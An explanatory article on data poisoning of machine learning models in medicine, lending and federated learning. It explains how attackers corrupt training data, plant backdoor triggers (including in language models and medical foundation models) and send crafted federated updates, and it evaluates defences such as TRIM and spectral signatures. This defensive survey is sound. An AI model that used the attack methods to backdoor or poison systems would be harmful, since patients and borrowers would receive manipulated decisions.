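# Defending machine learning models against data poisoning in healthcare, finance and federated learning

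## What data poisoning is and which defences exist

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's answers fit a collection of examples, such as past patients and the doses that suited them, or past card payments and whether they were fraudulent. Because the model's behaviour is learned from these examples rather than written by hand, anyone who can change the examples can change how the model behaves.

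The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned models that process images, text, and tables of medical and financial records.

Data poisoning corrupts a model's training, whereas evasion alters the inputs to a finished model and leaves the model itself unchanged. As an example of evasion, NIST cites a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Retraining on clean data removes the effects of poisoning but does not help against evasion, which does not depend on corrupted training data.

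### Untargeted poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse on all inputs. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages marked as spam or legitimate. They added spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter came to treat these words as signs of spam and threw out legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

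Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. The same researchers also built a focused attack, which made the filter block particular messages that the victim should have received. A supplier could use it to keep a rival's bid from a customer. Targeted poisoning barely changes overall accuracy, which is why NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The target can also be a whole group, such as every loan applicant from one district. NIST cites a proof that no general defence against this version is possible.

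A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to act twice, first altering the training data and later presenting the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses this requirement to distinguish backdoors from other poisoning. A defender can therefore also try to stop the attack when the trigger is presented, but the trigger may be hard to spot because it can be an everyday object, such as the sunglasses and earrings used in later experiments.

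Poisoning can also make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, according to evidence cited by Wang and Luan (2026) in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. For a hospital, revealing this is itself a breach.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so 100 messages out of 10,000 is a rate of 1%. The absolute number of poisoned examples can matter more when the dataset is huge. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model.

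### The record of real attacks

Almost everything known about poisoning comes from experiments. Three attacks on working systems have a source close to the event.

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Users coordinated to feed it abuse, partly through a "repeat after me" command. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that Tay went on to produce abuse unprompted, to people who had taken no part, which suggests it had learned from the abuse and was not just repeating it on command. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

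Groups of spammers have tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to shift the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account from Google, describes at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not claim that any of them succeeded. NIST dates the Gmail attacks nearer to 2016, but the first-hand account deserves more weight.

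The third case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files. McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual surge in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had used a tool to produce mutated copies of a single file. Some of the copies would not run but still counted as members of the family. MITRE classes the episode as an incident rather than an exercise and lists the culprit as unknown. The surge in files is better documented than its effect on any trained model.

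None of these targets was a hospital or a bank, and NIST's list of real cases includes neither. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists the poisoning of a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, as a "real-world" case, but that was a research study. Vendors' blogs describe poisoned fraud detectors and give loss figures, but cite no source that anyone can check. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed poisoning of a model in use at a hospital or a bank.

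NIST's explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that poisoning requires some control over training, which is hard to get in practice. But a victim of targeted poisoning may never notice it, and a bank that did notice would have reasons to keep quiet. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence about whether attacks are rare.

There are also signs of more recent activity, but the evidence is thinner. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors for large models, but the description is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false text to language models. The article's most striking example, a claim in a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that Donald Trump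 had died of rabies, may not be poisoning. Search summaries generally draw on web pages when answering a query, so the false text could have reached the model as an input rather than through training.

### What data, whose data, and where training happens

Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all kept learning from whatever the public sent them after release, so attackers could use channels that the operators had opened on purpose. A model's attack surface is every point at which an outsider or insider can influence what it learns. Three questions are enough to map most of it: what kind of data does the model learn from, who can write to that data, and where does training happen?

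What poisoned data can look like depends on the type of data. In a table, a false entry can be a plausible number, such as a blood pressure of 140 when the true reading was 120. In an image, an attacker can add a mark that a person overlooks or mistakes for a reflection. Text is harder to poison because an altered sentence should still make sense, though NIST cites attacks that manage this by changing characters, words or whole sentences. Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and triggers of a fixed form, and these defences do not always work on other types of data or triggers. For example, two methods for detecting poisoned images failed on malware classifiers when the attackers left the labels correct.

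Patients, customers, staff, suppliers, partner institutions and, for text, anyone with a website may be able to influence a model's training data, but they can influence different parts of it. A customer who disputes a card payment may in effect label it "fraud". A patient can influence their medical record, but usually not the diagnosis a doctor attaches to it. A supplier might provide an entire dataset or a finished model. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned records carry labels that an expert would accept. Clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned records than backdoors with wrong labels, but checking the labels will not expose them.

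An organisation that trains a model at one site can inspect every record. With federated learning, nobody can, because the data stays where it is, whether in several hospitals that train a model together or on millions of phones. This changes the problem enough to need a worked example.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model while the participants, called clients, keep their own data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own records and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule and adds the result to the model.

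The plainest rule is an average weighted by the number of records. For a single parameter:

new value = old value + (n₁/N)·u₁ + (n₂/N)·u₂ + (n₃/N)·u₃

Here n₁ is the number of records at client 1, u₁ is that client's update, and N is the total number of records. In an example with three hospitals, a parameter is currently 1.00.

| Hospital | Records | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
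| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.03 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | +0.18 |

The parameter moves to 1.18. A real model may have millions of parameters, and the server does the same sum for each.

Suppose someone corrupts the patient records at hospital A. The hospital unknowingly trains on bad data, and its update is −0.3. The weighted total drops to 0.12 and the parameter ends at 1.12 instead of 1.18, which may be only a minor problem.

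A malicious client can also skip training and send a corrupted update directly, which is called model poisoning. If A sends −11.5, its weighted contribution is −1.15, the total is −1.00, and the parameter becomes exactly zero. A can therefore choose the result with only a tenth of the records, provided it can guess what B and C will send. If the server doesn't check record counts, A can also raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.91 by claiming to have 9,100 records. Plain averaging doesn't limit how much one client can change the model, and robust aggregation rules are attempts to add such a limit.

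### Defences, from the arrival of data to recovery

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) sorts defences into three groups: detecting poison, repairing the model, and training so that the poison does not take effect. An operator can also act before the data arrive and after the model goes into use. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies defences by stage and by the access and trust they require. The second classification is probably more useful for choosing a defence, since a hospital that bought its model without the training records cannot use a method that needs them. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer can reliably prevent poisoning, and the assumptions behind each layer largely explain why.

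Provenance is a verifiable record of where each piece of data or each model came from and who changed it. Access control determines who has write access. Both rely on the people with permission being honest and on the data being sound when entered, since a record can have a complete history and still be false. Where the public must have write access, Bursztein recommends capping the share of the training data that any small group of users can supply. The cap only works if attackers cannot cheaply pose as many users, but Bursztein also describes a black market in accounts.

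Data sanitisation means finding and removing suspect records before training. It assumes that poison looks different from clean data or has a visible effect. It also requires access to the records and, according to eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, sometimes a separate set known to be clean. Nelson and colleagues devised an early method for spam filters, which trains the filter with and without a given message and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy. Sanitisation works better against an attacker who controls a large share of the data than against sparse, careful poisoning, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that stronger attacks can defeat it.

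Robust training limits the influence of bad records without identifying each one. A trimmed loss, for example, excludes the examples that the model fits worst. This assumes that bad records are a minority and that the defender runs the training. In medicine, trimming may also exclude genuine records from unusual patients, because the model fits those badly too. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record matters much, which offers some protection but reduces accuracy. According to eCampusOntario, that protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

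A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attacker has poisoned no more than a stated number of training records. Deep Partition Aggregation provides such a proof by splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each, and taking a vote. Each record is in only one part, so corrupting it can change at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "benign" and 15 vote "malignant". Nine poisoned records can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but ten could force a tie. The proof covers any attack within the limit, but the defender usually cannot observe how many records have been poisoned. Another drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

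Defenders can inspect a trained model for backdoors before release. Some methods assume that the trigger has a fixed form and position, and search for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into one class. Others train a second model to recognise poisoned ones, which can take thousands of example models. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues showed in work cited by NIST. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature present, which may often be true, but attackers have an incentive to design backdoors that violate this assumption.

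Output checks can catch poisoning only if it affects the cases being checked. Bursztein recommends running a new model beside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it performs accurately on a fixed "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content. This works well against untargeted poisoning, which NIST says usually shows up in standard performance measures, but a backdoored model can pass any test that does not include the trigger.

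Recovery after an attack is discovered can mean returning to an earlier model, retraining without the bad records, or altering the model to remove a backdoor. Investigators can sometimes trace a wrong output back to the training records responsible, which is called poison forensics. All of this depends on someone noticing the failure and on the organisation having kept old models and data it can still trust. Hershkovitz judges poison forensics to be immature and costly, along with unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular records without retraining from scratch. For now, the dependable option is to retrain from a trusted copy, at the full cost of a second training run.

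## Drug-dosing and loan-pricing models trained on tables

The blood thinner warfarin can cause bleeding if the dose is slightly too high and let clots form if it is slightly too low, and the right dose varies widely between patients. Researchers have built models that predict the dose from a table with one row per past patient and columns for things like genes and other medicines. A model that sets loan interest rates can use the same kind of table, with one row per borrower.

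Drug-dosing and loan-pricing models can both use linear regression, which multiplies the value in each column by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights that give the smallest mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and recorded values.

### How much damage poisoning can do

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, carried out the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They treat the attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training: given the genuine and poisoned records together, find the parameters that fit them best. The outer problem is the attacker's: find the poisoned records for which the resulting model does worst on clean data. In symbols:

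maximise over P: E(V, θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(T ∪ P, θ)

T is the set of genuine training records, P is the set of poisoned records, and θ is the model's parameters. Training minimises L, and E is the model's error on V, a set of clean records. The attacker therefore chooses poisoned records for their effect on the fitted model, and a record can have a large effect without looking strange.

The study used three public datasets covering 5,700 warfarin patients, loans from the Lending Club platform, and 1,460 house sales. It took 1,400 records from each and raised the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points. It tested four versions of linear regression, which differ in how they penalise large weights.

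The best-known result concerns warfarin. Poisoning at a rate of 20% changed the recommended dose by at least 93.49% for three quarters of patients and by at least 358.89% for a tenth of all patients. A change above 100% can only be an increase, so the model recommended more than four and a half times the original dose for that tenth. These figures follow the paper's detailed results, which list them as quantiles. The paper's summary calls them averages and applies the second to only a tenth of the three quarters. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients still had a change of about 75%. These were recommendations in an experiment, and no patient took the doses.

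The loan model was harder to damage, probably because interest rates fit a straight line poorly even before an attack. Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much, because attacks prepared on a substitute dataset were usually about as effective as attacks prepared on the real one.

### TRIM on six patients

The same paper introduced a trimmed-loss defence called TRIM. The gap between a record's actual value and the model's prediction is its residual, and TRIM works as follows:

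1. Decide how many records to keep, and fit the model to a random selection of that size.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the records with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing.

In an invented example, a model predicts the weekly dose for six patients as k × body weight, where k is its only parameter. Patient F needs 40 mg, but an attacker has changed the recorded dose to 10 mg. The hospital expects one bad record, so TRIM fits the model to five of the six. The k that best fits any group of records is the sum of weight × dose divided by the sum of weight². TRIM chooses the first set at random, and in this example it leaves out patient A, so the first fit includes the corrupted record.

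| Patient | Weight (kg) | Recorded dose (mg) | Residual, first fit (k = 0.310) | Residual, second fit (k = 0.403) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 21 | +5.5 | +0.9 |
| B | 60 | 23 | +4.4 | −1.2 |
| C | 70 | 29 | +7.3 | +0.8 |
| D | 80 | 31 | +6.2 | −1.2 |
| E | 90 | 37 | +9.1 | +0.8 |
| F | 100 | 10 | −21.0 | −30.3 |

In the first fit, F lowers the predictions, so the model predicts too small a dose for every genuine patient. F still has the largest residual, so TRIM drops F, restores A and refits. F's residual is even larger in the second fit, so TRIM keeps the same five records and stops. The recommended dose for an 80 kg patient is now 32.2 mg, compared with 25.4 mg from a model trained on all six records.

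### TRIM against older methods

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with four older methods. They left one, a robust regression method by Chen and colleagues, out of their graphs because its results varied so widely. Of the other three, Huber regression keeps every record but gives large residuals less influence than ordinary regression does. RANSAC fits the model to random samples and rejects any fit that leaves too many outliers. RONI is the with-and-without test that Nelson and colleagues devised for spam filters.

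With TRIM, the mean squared error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case. The other methods were unreliable. In one attack on the house-price data, poisoning multiplied the error by 60. RANSAC reduced it to 4.66 times the original level, but RONI made it 18% higher than with no defence, and Huber regression more than tripled it. Across all the comparisons, TRIM's error was lower than Huber's by a factor of up to 1,295, RANSAC's by up to 75 and RONI's by up to 71. According to the researchers, the older methods were unreliable because they look for outliers, or for single records that do obvious harm, while the poisoned records resembled genuine data and did their damage collectively.

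The comparison favors TRIM in one respect, because the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned records, which a hospital would not know.

### Not knowing how many records are bad

If the hospital in the example had guessed two bad records instead of one, TRIM would have removed a genuine patient along with F. If it had guessed none, F would have stayed in. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) measured this effect on real data in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. When the true poisoning rate was 4%, the model's error on new cases rose whether the guess was too low or too high.

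iTrim, a version of TRIM, estimates how many records are poisoned. It runs TRIM with a series of guesses (0%, 2%, 4% and so on) and measures how well the model fits the remaining records each time. While poisoned records remain, each higher guess improves the fit sharply. Once they are gone, further trimming removes only genuine records and the fit barely improves. iTrim picks the first guess at which the improvement falls below a small threshold. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

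One test used warfarin data with 2% poison, roughly the share supplied by one of the dataset's 59 contributors. Poisoning raised the average size of the dosing error by up to about 31%, and the number of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one) typically fell by a fifth. With the iTrim defense, the error rose by at most 3%, and for most models it did not rise.

Among the older methods, Huber regression doesn't need to know the number of poisoned records because it removes nothing, and RONI doesn't need it because it judges each record separately. When Jagielski and colleagues ran RANSAC, they used the true number to decide which fits to accept, which gave it the same unrealistic advantage as TRIM.

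Huber regression did surprisingly well in the 2020 study, where its error rose by less than 1% without any other defence. One likely reason is that the attack moved doses to the far end of the permitted range, which produces the large residuals that Huber regression is designed to discount. The poisoning rate was also much lower than the 20% maximum that Jagielski and colleagues tested. Good results against one attack, including iTrim's, are therefore a poor guide to how a defence will do against another.

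### Poison that looks ordinary

Suppose the attacker had changed F's dose from 40 mg to 38 mg. With the same starting selection, E now has the largest residual by a small margin, so TRIM drops E and keeps the corrupted record. The recommendation for an 80 kg patient is then 31.4 mg, while a model trained on all six records would have given 31.7 mg. The defence makes the recommendation slightly worse, although the harm is small in either case. An attacker who wants to stay this close to the genuine data needs many more records to do serious damage.

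Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same pattern in real data. Their attack has a setting that trades damage against the risk of detection. They tested it on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, against TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method that looks for records with an unusual influence on the model. At the stealthiest setting, the model's error was larger with most of the defences than with no defence.

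Trimming also fails when too many records are poisoned. The model then shifts so far towards the poisoned records that the genuine ones have the larger residuals. In a simulated example, this happened to TRIM at a poisoning rate of around 24%, even though it was given the correct number of poisoned records.

These tests are hard because the attacker knew the training data and the model. The high poisoning rates are also more plausible for networks of cheap sensors, which can share a single security flaw, than for a hospital's patient records. But the weakness is general. Trimming relies on the assumption that bad records fit the model badly, and fraud that imitates normal transactions exploits a similar assumption in banking. iTrim would probably struggle here too, because removing well-disguised poison would not produce the sharp improvement it is designed to detect.

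Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose an alternative called BayesClean, which needs no estimate of the number of bad records. It fits a model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, and rejects records that fall too far outside the range. Poison that conflicts with the genuine data widens the range, so the cut-off adapts. BayesClean did about as well as the other methods at low poisoning rates and better than most at rates above 20% to 30%. DUTI also did well on three of the four datasets, but it requires a small set of records the defender already trusts.

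### Genuine patients and borrowers who do not fit

F's record could also be genuine, because some people need very little warfarin. If 10 mg a week was the right dose for F, TRIM would still discard the record, because it removes records with large residuals whatever the cause. The model would then recommend 40 mg a week to the next patient like F, four times the correct dose.

The warfarin dataset includes two genes that affect the dose, so a dosing model trained on it can allow for many unusual patients. It cannot do so when the table omits the reason for an unusual dose, or when too few patients share that reason for the model to learn from. Loan-pricing models have the same problem. If a few borrowers with short credit histories received low interest rates for good reasons, their records may have large residuals, and trimming those records removes the evidence that such people can be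 a good risk.

The usual measures of success can miss this harm. Both warfarin studies measure their defences by results across all patients, which can improve while results for a small group get worse. On the house-price data, one model's error after poisoning and trimming was 6% lower than the unpoisoned model's. Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage to plain linear regression. If there is one poisoned record for every five genuine ones, the best possible trimmed model has at most 1.25 times the original error on a subset containing 80% of the genuine records. The proof sets no limit for the other 20%, which could include the patients who are hardest to dose. It also does not fully cover TRIM, which may not find the best possible trimmed model.

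A hospital or lender can lose fewer genuine records by reviewing the ones that trimming picks out. BayesClean already flags a middle band of records for inspection, although these were simply rejected in its experiments. A reviewer can check the flagged records against the original chart or loan file and restore the genuine ones. Comparing the discarded records with the rest can also show whether they come mainly from one group of people.

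### Backdoors and tree ensembles

Many decisions based on tables are choices between categories, such as whether to grant a loan. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes a hypothetical attack that reverses the default labels on selected past loans, so that a credit-scoring model approves risky borrowers or refuses sound ones. Models for these decisions are often tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, including the widely used XGBoost. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each a sequence of simple questions about the table's columns.

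Attackers can plant backdoors in tree ensembles. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) did so in XGBoost, and also in three neural networks, using five datasets, including bank marketing and credit card fraud. The trigger was a pattern of small changes across a row's columns. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time in most cases, and accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed. The attack worked on XGBoost even though the researchers had designed the trigger on a different model. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that cleans data and trains models automatically, without setting off any warning.

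The defences tested mostly failed. Isolation Forest, a common outlier detector, flagged 520 rows in a census dataset that contained 520 poisoned rows, but all the rows it flagged were clean. Two methods for finding backdoors in trained models detected nothing. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of a neural network and briefly retrains it, nearly eliminated the backdoor in one credit card model but left it 91% effective in another.

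These experiments assume an attacker who can change both the columns and the labels, and who can later present a row containing the trigger. The second condition is harder to meet in practice than in a test. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, notes that the altered values must be realistic and that some columns cannot be changed at all. For example, an applicant can round up their income but cannot easily choose their age. The same study warns that tampering with one branch office's data could be enough for an attack.

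How well a type of model resists poisoning depends on the attack. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training data. A random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while logistic regression, a linear model for choosing between categories, lost five to seven. Backdoor attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model tested. The experiments used small images, not real tables, so the figures may not apply exactly to models trained on tables.

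Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, found the reverse ranking for a targeted attack on 30 tabular datasets. The attack inserts exact copies of one person's row with the wrong label, to change the prediction for that person alone. It almost always succeeded against a random forest and hardly ever against logistic regression. A lender that switched to a random forest to cope with careless labelling could therefore become more vulnerable to an applicant who can get a false record into the data.

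Alparslan mainly studies tabular foundation models, a newer type of model that learns in advance from a large number of mostly artificial tables and then makes predictions from whatever labelled rows the user supplies, without further training. One false row among as many as 2,400 reversed 53% of the correct predictions in one such model and 65% in another, and three false rows reversed almost all of them. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) used a backdoor to get malicious network traffic past two of these models at least 95% of the time, with only 10 poisoned rows out of 2,000. Their main trigger used values far outside the normal range, which a simple range check would catch.

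Exact copies are also easy to catch by searching for duplicates of a row before making a prediction about it, but a near copy could escape that search. When the rows come straight from a live database, an attacker can insert a false row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards, so inspecting the table later won't reveal it. Alparslan therefore recommends restricting who can write to the source table and recording the rows behind each prediction.

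## Medical image classifiers with hidden triggers

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", and regularly retrains it on images from its own archive. Staff with routine access to the archive can add images or change labels. One of them puts a small bright square in the corner of some pneumonia X-rays and relabels them "normal". After the next retraining, the classifier calls almost any X-ray with the square normal, even if the patient has pneumonia.

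### Why a backdoored classifier passes its tests

A hospital would normally test the new classifier on images it kept out of training. None of these has the square, so the backdoor doesn't affect the result. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted a backdoor of this kind by poisoning 1% of a set of chest X-rays. The classifier then misclassified 98.9% of pneumonia X-rays as normal when they had the square. Its accuracy on X-rays without the square was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for a classifier trained without poisoning.

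Accuracy on the training images is no more informative. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that a backdoored model also has a low error on these images, because it has learned to give the poisoned ones their false labels. The same problem arises if the hospital draws its test images from the poisoned archive. A few of them will have the square and the label "normal", so the classifier's wrong answers on them will be counted as correct.

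The hospital can't add the trigger to its test images because it doesn't know what the trigger is. Two widely used detection methods avoid this problem by examining the numbers inside the classifier.

### Spectral signatures

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The numbers from a late layer are called features, and the network bases its answer on them. During training, a square that always appears with the label "normal" is a very useful clue, so the network learns to amplify it. The poisoned images therefore end up with features unlike those of genuine normal X-rays.

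Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a detection method:

1. Train the classifier on all the images, including any poisoned ones.
2. Take the features of every image with a given label, and subtract the average for that label.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
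5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

In symbols, the score of an image is:

score = ((f − m) · v)²

Here f is the image's list of features, m is the average list for images with the same label, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. In an invented example, six X-rays are labeled "normal" and the network computes only two features. One of the six, F, is really a pneumonia X-ray with the square.

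| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Distance from average along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| F | 5 | 12 | +9 | 81 |

Feature 1 averages 5 and feature 2 averages 3. Almost all the variation is in feature 2, so v points along it, and F's score is nine times the next highest. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, and v usually combines many of them.

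Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of 5,000. In one run with 250, the backdoor worked on 83.3% of images with the trigger. The method removed all but 24 of the poisoned images, and after retraining the backdoor worked on only 0.2%. Results were similar in most other runs. The method failed on the raw pixels because ordinary differences between photographs obscured the trigger.

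The hospital has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it would remove 3,750 images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of them clean. In a medical archive, the clean images removed could include unusual forms of a disease, much as trimming can discard the records of unusual warfarin patients.

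Rare poison is also harder to separate from clean images. The researchers prove that the method works if the squared distance between the average features of the clean and poisoned images is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on how much the features vary within each group. For the proof to cover poison that makes up 1% of a class instead of 10%, the two averages must be about 3.2 times as far apart.

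### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same kind of features but sort the images into groups:

1. Train the classifier on all the images and record the features of each one.
2. Within each class, compress the features to about ten numbers per image.
3. Split the class into two groups with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.
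4. Decide whether the smaller group is poisoned.

Of the six X-rays above, k-means would put F in one group and the rest in the other. The fourth step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class.

The simplest check is to compare the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually contained about 15% of the images, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain the classifier without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If it classifies most of the X-rays labelled "normal" as "pneumonia", they are probably poisoned. A radiologist could also look at a sample.

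On handwritten digits with 10% poison, Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, while clustering the raw pixels was right only 58.6% of the time. Their method also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, probably because the network had to learn what separates one label from another but not the differences between images with the same label. This is encouraging for medicine, where images labelled "normal" come from many kinds of body and scanner.

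Neither method needs a set of images known to be clean, but both need the whole training set, so a hospital cannot use them against a backdoor planted by a partner hospital that does not share its images.

### Combining the two methods

Tamang's study, dated September 2026, tested whether the two methods work better together. It used CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a public dataset with 4,708 training images of chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was a bright 3-by-3-pixel square. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the images, and trained five classifiers at each rate and five more on clean data.

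Spectral signatures gave each image a rank within its class, from 0 to 1. Activation clustering gave it a flag of 1 if it was in the smaller group and that group made up no more than 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. The combined score is the average of the rank and the flag.

The table gives the AUROC for each of the two scores, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Clustering only flags an image or doesn't, so its column shows the share of poisoned images it flagged. The third column shows the poisoned share of the class the attacker chose, calculated from the size of each class.

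| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of chosen class | Spectral signatures (AUROC) | Clustering (poison found) | Combined (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
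| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the combined score beat spectral signatures at every rate. But clustering alone found nearly all the poisoned images, and the study never compares clustering with the combined score on the same measure, so combining the methods may have added nothing.

Tamang also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top tenth of its class. In one X-ray run at the 5% rate, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while the stricter rule found 145. This was the most it could find, because the class had 1,449 images and the rule can flag only a tenth of them.

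Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Half of the chosen class was poisoned, so the smaller group probably exceeded the 35% limit, and clustering flagged nothing. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but a possible reason is that the score measures distance from the class average. The poisoned images are far from that average when there are few of them, but when they make up half the class, the average lies midway between the two groups and both get similar scores. The AUROC mostly falls as the poisoned share of the class rises, which fits this explanation. Poisoning half the class this way would also double its size, which a hospital could notice by counting labels before each retraining.

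Clustering flagged no clean X-rays in any of the five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged none in three runs, but 1,731 of the 50,000 images in one run and 1,499 in another. These are 34.6% and 30% of a single class, so in each case one clean class may have split unevenly enough to be flagged under the 35% limit. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so a hospital could repeat the check from several starting points and see whether the same images are flagged each time.

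The X-ray results are promising, but the images were tiny, the trigger was obvious, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. These are common weaknesses. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and almost none against an attacker who knew about the defence. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the results varied substantially with the dataset, model and attack.

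### Backdoors in medical foundation models

Many hospitals don't have enough labelled images to train a classifier from scratch, but they can adapt a medical foundation model, which has already learned from a very large number of medical images and their descriptions. One way to do this is prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a prompt, a short list of numbers that goes in front of each class name. Prompts are small and easy to share, so a hospital might download one or order one from a supplier.

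*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts with backdoors in four such models, using six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The trigger, a small patch combined with noise too faint to see, produced the attacker's chosen answer between 82% and 100% of the time. Some backdoors still worked when the researchers moved the prompt and trigger to a different model.

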